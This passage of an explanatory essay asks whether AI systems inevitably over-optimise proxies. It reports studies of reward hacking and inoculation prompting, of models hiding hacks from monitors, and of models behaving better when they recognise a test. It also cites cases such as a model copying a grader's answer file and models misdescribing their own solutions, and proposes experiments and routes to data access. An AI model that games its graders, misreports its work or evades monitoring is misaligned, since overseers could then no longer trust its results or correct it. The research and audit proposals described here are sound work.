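Three changes did work: preventing the model from hacking, varying the safety training to cover more than chat, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. With the third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still hacked in nearly every episode, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker if it breaks a rule to earn a reward, but not if it has permission. Anthropic's written principles for Claude now include a passage that permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments.

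Inoculation may let developers limit the wider damage even if they fail to stop a model from exploiting its training tasks. The original problem would remain, because a coding agent that fakes its test results is still useless to someone who needs working code. The experiment used tasks chosen for their vulnerability and gave the model information about exploits, which made hacking much more likely than usual. It therefore shows that hacking can spread, but not how often it spreads in normal training.

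### Less hacking, or less visible hacking?

Paul Christiano, whose 2019 scenario appeared in the section on competition, gave a much more pessimistic warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, a falling rate of observed gaming could itself be a symptom of the problem, because a model that can predict its graders well enough could also avoid gaming them when it would be caught.

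Measured rates of hacking can't test a forecast of takeover, but there is evidence on whether models think about their graders. Early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most of the longer agentic coding episodes, even though its instructions didn't mention one. The rate didn't rise much as training continued, and it was only about 5% in environments meant to teach good behaviour. Anthropic thinks that most of this reasoning did not lead to gaming. So models consider how they will be scored, which is necessary for the behaviour Christiano fears but far from sufficient.

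Training can also teach a model to conceal its hacking. METR describes how this could happen if a developer penalises a model whenever a second model, used as a monitor, catches it hacking. The penalties discourage obvious hacks, but they also reward hacks that the monitor misses. METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fix them, so that the model gains nothing from concealment. After its audit, Anthropic both removed the faulty environments and added new ones that discourage hacking.

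#### How much could monitors be missing?

METR's early work gives a rough idea of how much its detectors missed. It searched one set of runs by an older Claude model by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The first method found three hacks and the second found four, two of which the first also found. The first method therefore caught half of the hacks that the second found. If the methods miss hacks independently, the first caught about half of all the hacks, which puts the total at about six, one more than the five METR found. This estimate is based on very few hacks, and both methods may miss the same subtle ones, in which case the true total would be higher.

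Hidden cheating can explain a falling measured rate only if detection gets worse as fast as the rate falls. Anthropic's judge measured a rate of 0.06% for Mythos 5.1, against 0.44% for the worst earlier model and 0.12% for the best. Suppose the judge caught 90% of rewarded cheating by the earlier models. If Mythos 5.1 cheated as often as the worst of them, the judge caught only about 12% of its cheating, which is a large drop given that the same judge graded every model. If it cheated as often as the best, the judge caught 45%, which is easier to believe.

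Some evidence suggests detection is getting harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that monitoring may become harder. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

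#### Behaving well because it is a test

A model could also hack less in tests than elsewhere, and even perfect monitoring of the tests would not reveal this. The system card for Mythos 5.2, the November version of the model, reports results from tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic used them to judge that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a significant choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

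A small experiment by peralice measured this directly. It gave models one task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's rate was 40% lower than the older model's without the line announcing the test, and 87% lower with it. An evaluator whose tests are easy to recognise would therefore have reported about twice the improvement found in an unannounced test. Even the 40% figure may overstate the improvement, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without being told.

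The same post shows how easily a reviewer can miss the remaining problems. Fable 5.2 scored so well on the wider benchmark that the post's author at first took the few flagged runs for grader mistakes, but on closer inspection the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate, ordinary programming task with known flaws in its scoring. Its overall tendency to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders seemed similar to that of Opus 5.5. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

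METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults. It argues that tests run from outside just before a release can't distinguish an honest model from one that has learned to evade monitoring, and that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

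The lower rates probably reflect both less hacking and hacking that is harder to detect. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the warning, and on shared tasks graded by the same judge, Anthropic's models misreported their work less often, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the improvement is clearest for blatant shortcuts that developers now test for and train against. The evidence is much weaker for subtler faults, such as overstating what a solution does, which users are least likely to notice.

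## What observations would count for or against inevitability

Falling rates of detected cheating are ambiguous evidence, and so are some other observations. Testing predictions that could turn out wrong would give clearer evidence, and each step in the argument for inevitability implies such predictions.

To test the measurement link, a researcher would review a company's release decisions and count how often a score decided the outcome and how often someone overruled it. The pressure link predicts that as a product gains users, its developer should run more A/B tests, give users' reactions more weight in training or retrain more often, and should fall behind competitors if it tries to stop. The harm link predicts that, at the pressure companies actually apply, the goal is met less well than it would have been without the optimisation.

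### Exceptions and rates

One lasting exception would refute the strict claim of inevitability. Testing the claim that harm is the default requires knowing what share of large AI products over-optimise within, say, five years, and whether that share is lower among developers who took a particular precaution. There are few such products, so even if ten of them all avoided over-optimising, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. That calculation also assumes the ten are independent, which products from the same company are not.

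A fair counterexample to the strict claim would meet four conditions:

- The system serves a very large number of people. The European Union applies its strictest platform rules from 45 million monthly users, which is a convenient line.
- Its users can easily switch to a rival that pushes the proxy harder.
- It lasts at least three years, long enough for the developer to replace the model several times.
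- Someone checks the goal with a measure that nobody optimises, which means that nobody trains on it, chooses between versions with it or pays bonuses for it.

Over that period the audited goal must not fall, and the company must stay in business without giving up its restraint.

No case described so far meets all four conditions. YouTube kept its viewers after demoting trashy videos, but the evidence for this is watch time, which is itself a proxy. OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but it did this by training on a sycophancy score, which is also a proxy. The same standard should apply to cases that seem to support inevitability. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days, so that episode can't show that competition makes such faults last.

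### Raising the pressure in steps

The most direct test of the harm link is to increase the pressure deliberately. A developer would train five versions of a chatbot that differ only in how hard training pushes towards thumbs-up clicks, and give each version to a random group of users. Experts would then judge 5,000 replies from each version without knowing which version produced them. The figures below are invented. The last three columns give the percentage of replies the experts would call sound if each view were right.

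| Pressure | Thumbs-up rate (the proxy) | Sound replies: net harm | Sound replies: distortion only | Sound replies: benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Low | 66% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Medium | 70% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| High | 73% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| Very high | 75% | 44% | 53% | 61% |

With 5,000 replies per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 2 percentage points. The experts could tell the three views apart at very high pressure, but not at low pressure, where the goal rises by about the same amount in every column. A cautious company that never went beyond the second row could not tell which view is right. A company that watched only its thumbs-up rate could not tell either, because that rate is the same on all three views. At ten minutes a reply, the whole audit would take one expert a little over two years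 of work, which a large company could easily afford.

The experiment would not show what thumbs-up rate competition leads companies to reach. Under the net-harm view, users benefit somewhat if the industry settles at 70%, but are worse off than with no tuning if competition drives it to 75%. Someone would also have to determine where real products fall on that scale.

Existing laboratory versions of this test, such as the one by Aouad and colleagues, are imperfect because they use a reward model in place of people, and they may also use too little feedback. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, if ratings carry over fully from one prompt to another, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful amount of optimisation, from about 7 nats to about 14. An academic team with little data would therefore probably see performance on the intended goal fall after less optimisation than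 a company with much more data would, and might wrongly conclude that the company was already doing harm.

The main confounder is the training itself, because long tuning can damage a model's abilities whatever it rewards. To control for this, the developer could train other versions for just as long on thumbs-up clicks shuffled at random among the replies. If those versions got just as bad, the proxy would not be the cause.

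### Giving one model more tools

Researchers could run the test that Wang and Huang propose by tuning copies of one office assistant, with 5, 20 and 80 tools, solely on whether they finish their tasks. They would then check behaviour the score left out, such as opening unnecessary files or passing an outdated figure from one program to another. Wang and Huang predict that this unscored behaviour will get worse as the number of tools grows. It should not get worse if coverage matters less than they think, or if unscored behaviour improves along with task completion.

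However, a long list of tools also makes it harder for a model to choose the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from short lists whose length varied with the request, and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools. On requests where the search software had included the right tool but not ranked it first, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. An assistant with 80 tools could therefore do worse on unscored qualities simply because it has trouble choosing between them.

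Confusion should lower both the scored and unscored qualities, whereas distortion should lower only the unscored ones. Researchers could also compare the tuned assistant with an untuned copy at each number of tools. A further check would be to add tools that are irrelevant to every task, which would lengthen the list without creating many new combinations to get wrong.

The nearest existing evidence comes from varying the length of the task instead. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs with tempting shortcuts, and scored correctness separately from cheating because a model can reach the right answer by cheating. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. It found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. Cheating became more common in longer chains of tasks, which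 is roughly what Wang and Huang would expect. But simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing the success rate. This suggests that keeping up takes modest effort, at least for known shortcuts.

### Comparing advertising with subscriptions

If financial incentives determine how companies behave, assistants funded by advertising should increasingly optimise for holding users' attention, and those funded by subscriptions should do so less. The strict claim of inevitability predicts that both will get worse, because subscription renewals are also a proxy. A large difference between them would count against that claim. If neither got worse, that would support the view that deployed systems are under little pressure to optimise proxies.

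A simple comparison between products would not settle whether this pressure is inevitable. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans could carry ads in May 2026 and its more expensive plans did not, but these plans also differ in other ways. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopolist that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan together. In this model, when partly ad-supported plans exist beside ad-free ones, the middle plans are worse than they would be under pure subscription, while some people on the fully ad-supported plan are better off. A company might therefore make a cheap plan worse to sell an expensive one, without trying to capture attention.

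The spread of advertising from country to country offers a better comparison. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, gives the new total as 89. Researchers could track the free plan's answers before and after the change, both in the 26 countries and in places that had no ads yet. But OpenAI may train one model for everybody. If advertising changed how it trained that model, answers would change everywhere at once and the comparison would miss the effect. A comparison with companies that carry no ads could detect a global change, but it would again be confounded by differences between companies.

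Researchers would also need a good measure of commercial influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines a study in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle instruction from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In twelve models, a short request from the user for a table was enough to counter the instruction. The paper also found such rates hard to reproduce from a published description alone. The rates measure whether a model will obey an operator who wants to sell something, but they provide little evidence about whether operators are under pressure to give such instructions.

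### Behaviour that keeps users without helping them

Better answers also bring users back, so the informative behaviours are those that could retain users without helping them. The forum post that estimated the pressure from A/B tests suggests several: agreeing with a mistaken belief, prolonging a conversation after answering the question, hiding uncertainty so that the user doesn't try another chatbot, encouraging emotional attachment, and recommending a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the feature free.

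Researchers could write a few hundred conversations that give a chatbot the chance to do these things, and run them before and after every release by several companies. They should use the ordinary app, because models can behave better when they recognise a test. The version of the same model offered to programmers, where there is one, would be a useful comparison because companies change it less often.

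Steadily growing pressure should produce a rising trend. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, ten or more of twelve releases would raise it only about 2% of the time. If the pressure is not inevitable, there should be no trend, or rises that companies soon reverse.

The main problem is telling helpful behaviour from unhelpful behaviour. A follow-up question from an AI system can waste one person's time and lead another to something important. A company could test whether a behaviour helps by switching it off for a random group of users. If they returned less often but solved their problems just as well, the behaviour had been increasing return visits, the proxy, without helping users. Outsiders can't run that experiment, so they would have to rely on cases where almost nobody could benefit, such as when a system agrees with a plain factual error.

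### Following companies that gave up a proxy

The economic form of the claim predicts that a company that stops optimising a profitable proxy will lose users to its rivals or quietly start optimising it again. Researchers could test this by listing companies when they announce such a change and following each for perhaps five years. Starting from today's well-known examples would bias the result, because companies that gave up a proxy and then failed are easy to forget.

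Researchers could study companies that stop optimising a narrow proxy, recording each company's market share and what replaced the proxy. The replacement matters because it may be another proxy. Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions", for example, exchanged one set of counts for another. If most of the companies kept their users without returning to narrow proxies, that would be strong evidence that optimising them is not economically necessary. A few successes would not show that companies can generally afford to stop if most of those studied went back.

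Companies choose when to give up a proxy, though, and may do so because it no longer makes money or because a scandal has made it too expensive, as at Wells Fargo. Restraint that a court or regulator imposes is more informative. Meta's settlement limits American teenagers' time on its apps, so researchers could see whether those teenagers move to apps with looser limits more than teenagers elsewhere do. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that the British government expects similar protections for UK users, which would remove British teenagers as a comparison group. She also asks who will be able to check independently whether the limits work.

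### Losses that nobody measures

All five tests may miss the loss of any part of the goal that can't be measured. If sound replies rose from 50% to 61%, as in the benign-errors column of the invented example, a defender of the inevitability claim could still argue that the experts judged single replies and missed a slower effect, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

No audit can rule out a hidden loss, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the gain. If the experts' judgement covers three-quarters of what matters, and the hidden quarter also starts at 50 on the same scale, the hidden part would have to fall below 17. If the hidden part made up half of what matters, a fall to 39 would be enough. People can then argue about whether a loss of that size is plausible.

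A claim of hidden loss is also easier to test if the people making it say in advance where the loss will eventually show. For example, worse reasoning should lead to worse decisions, and careless code should need more repairs. If they answer every failed prediction by saying the loss must be somewhere else, no observation can count against the claim. Optimists, in turn, should look beyond what is easy to check, because an audit limited to that is poor evidence that nothing else got worse.

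Delayed outcomes catch some of what an early audit misses, but they have their own bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that they arrive slowly and exist only for work that someone allowed to proceed. Suppose reviewers accept 60 of an agent's 100 changes and 3 of those later break, then accept only 40 of 100 from a worse version and 2 of those break. The failure rate is 5% both times, so it doesn't show the decline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises developers to watch whether the proxy still predicts a separate measure of quality. A weakening link can give an earlier warning, but it doesn't prove that the goal is suffering, because the link can weaken while performance on the goal keeps improving.

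Expert audits are faster, but experts may share users' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident prose. Drawing the audit's questions at random from a large pool after training ends would keep anyone from preparing for them.

Randomised holdouts can reveal slow effects that don't show up in any single reply. For a year or more, a company would give a random group of users a chatbot trained without user reactions. The group should still receive every other improvement, or the comparison would mix the effect of the proxy with that of an older, weaker model. Even a perfect holdout would miss harm to people other than the users, such as their friends.

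### Evidence that should change few minds

For now, both sides rely on anecdotes, such as a chatbot praising a ridiculous business plan or a company prospering after it gave up a source of revenue. These are weak evidence because they don't show how often such cases occur.

Experiments with simulated users can show that a mechanism is possible but not that it is inevitable, because the experimenter could as easily write sceptical users who punish flattery. Company metrics come from real people but usually measure the proxy rather than the goal it stands for. If retention falls after a company holds back from optimising a proxy, that doesn't show that the restraint failed, because users may leave once they have what they came for.

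### What researchers can obtain

Most of the useful data belongs to the companies, and outsiders have been losing access to it. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool the following year. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that a British expert group found researchers still face significant barriers.

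The EU has gone furthest in the other direction. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples, including A/B test results, records of what individuals saw and how they responded, and the data behind personalised recommendations. Commercial sensitivity doesn't automatically entitle a company to refuse, though the regulator may require researchers to work with the data in a secure environment. A/B results would be especially valuable because they could show which versions a company rejected as well as which it released.

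The conditions are fairly strict. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors, mental well-being or elections. Regulators have 80 working days, or about four months, to pass on a request or explain why they can't, and the company can then ask for changes. The route opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

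Chatbots are only now coming under these rules. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine and must meet the extra duties by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is unsettled. It matters here because flattery and emotional dependence arise mostly in conversation, not in search.

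Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. They have helped build a searchable library of them, which makes it easier to compare companies' statements about their risks from year to year, but can't provide the experimental results behind those statements.

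Even full access would leave gaps, because the access rules do not oblige a company to run new experiments, and it can answer a request by showing that the data doesn't exist. European researchers might obtain the results of past A/B tests and use them to look for behaviour that retains users without helping them. Increasing the optimisation pressure on a real product in steps would still require a willing developer. The rules also cover only designated services, which excludes most coding agents and smaller companion apps.
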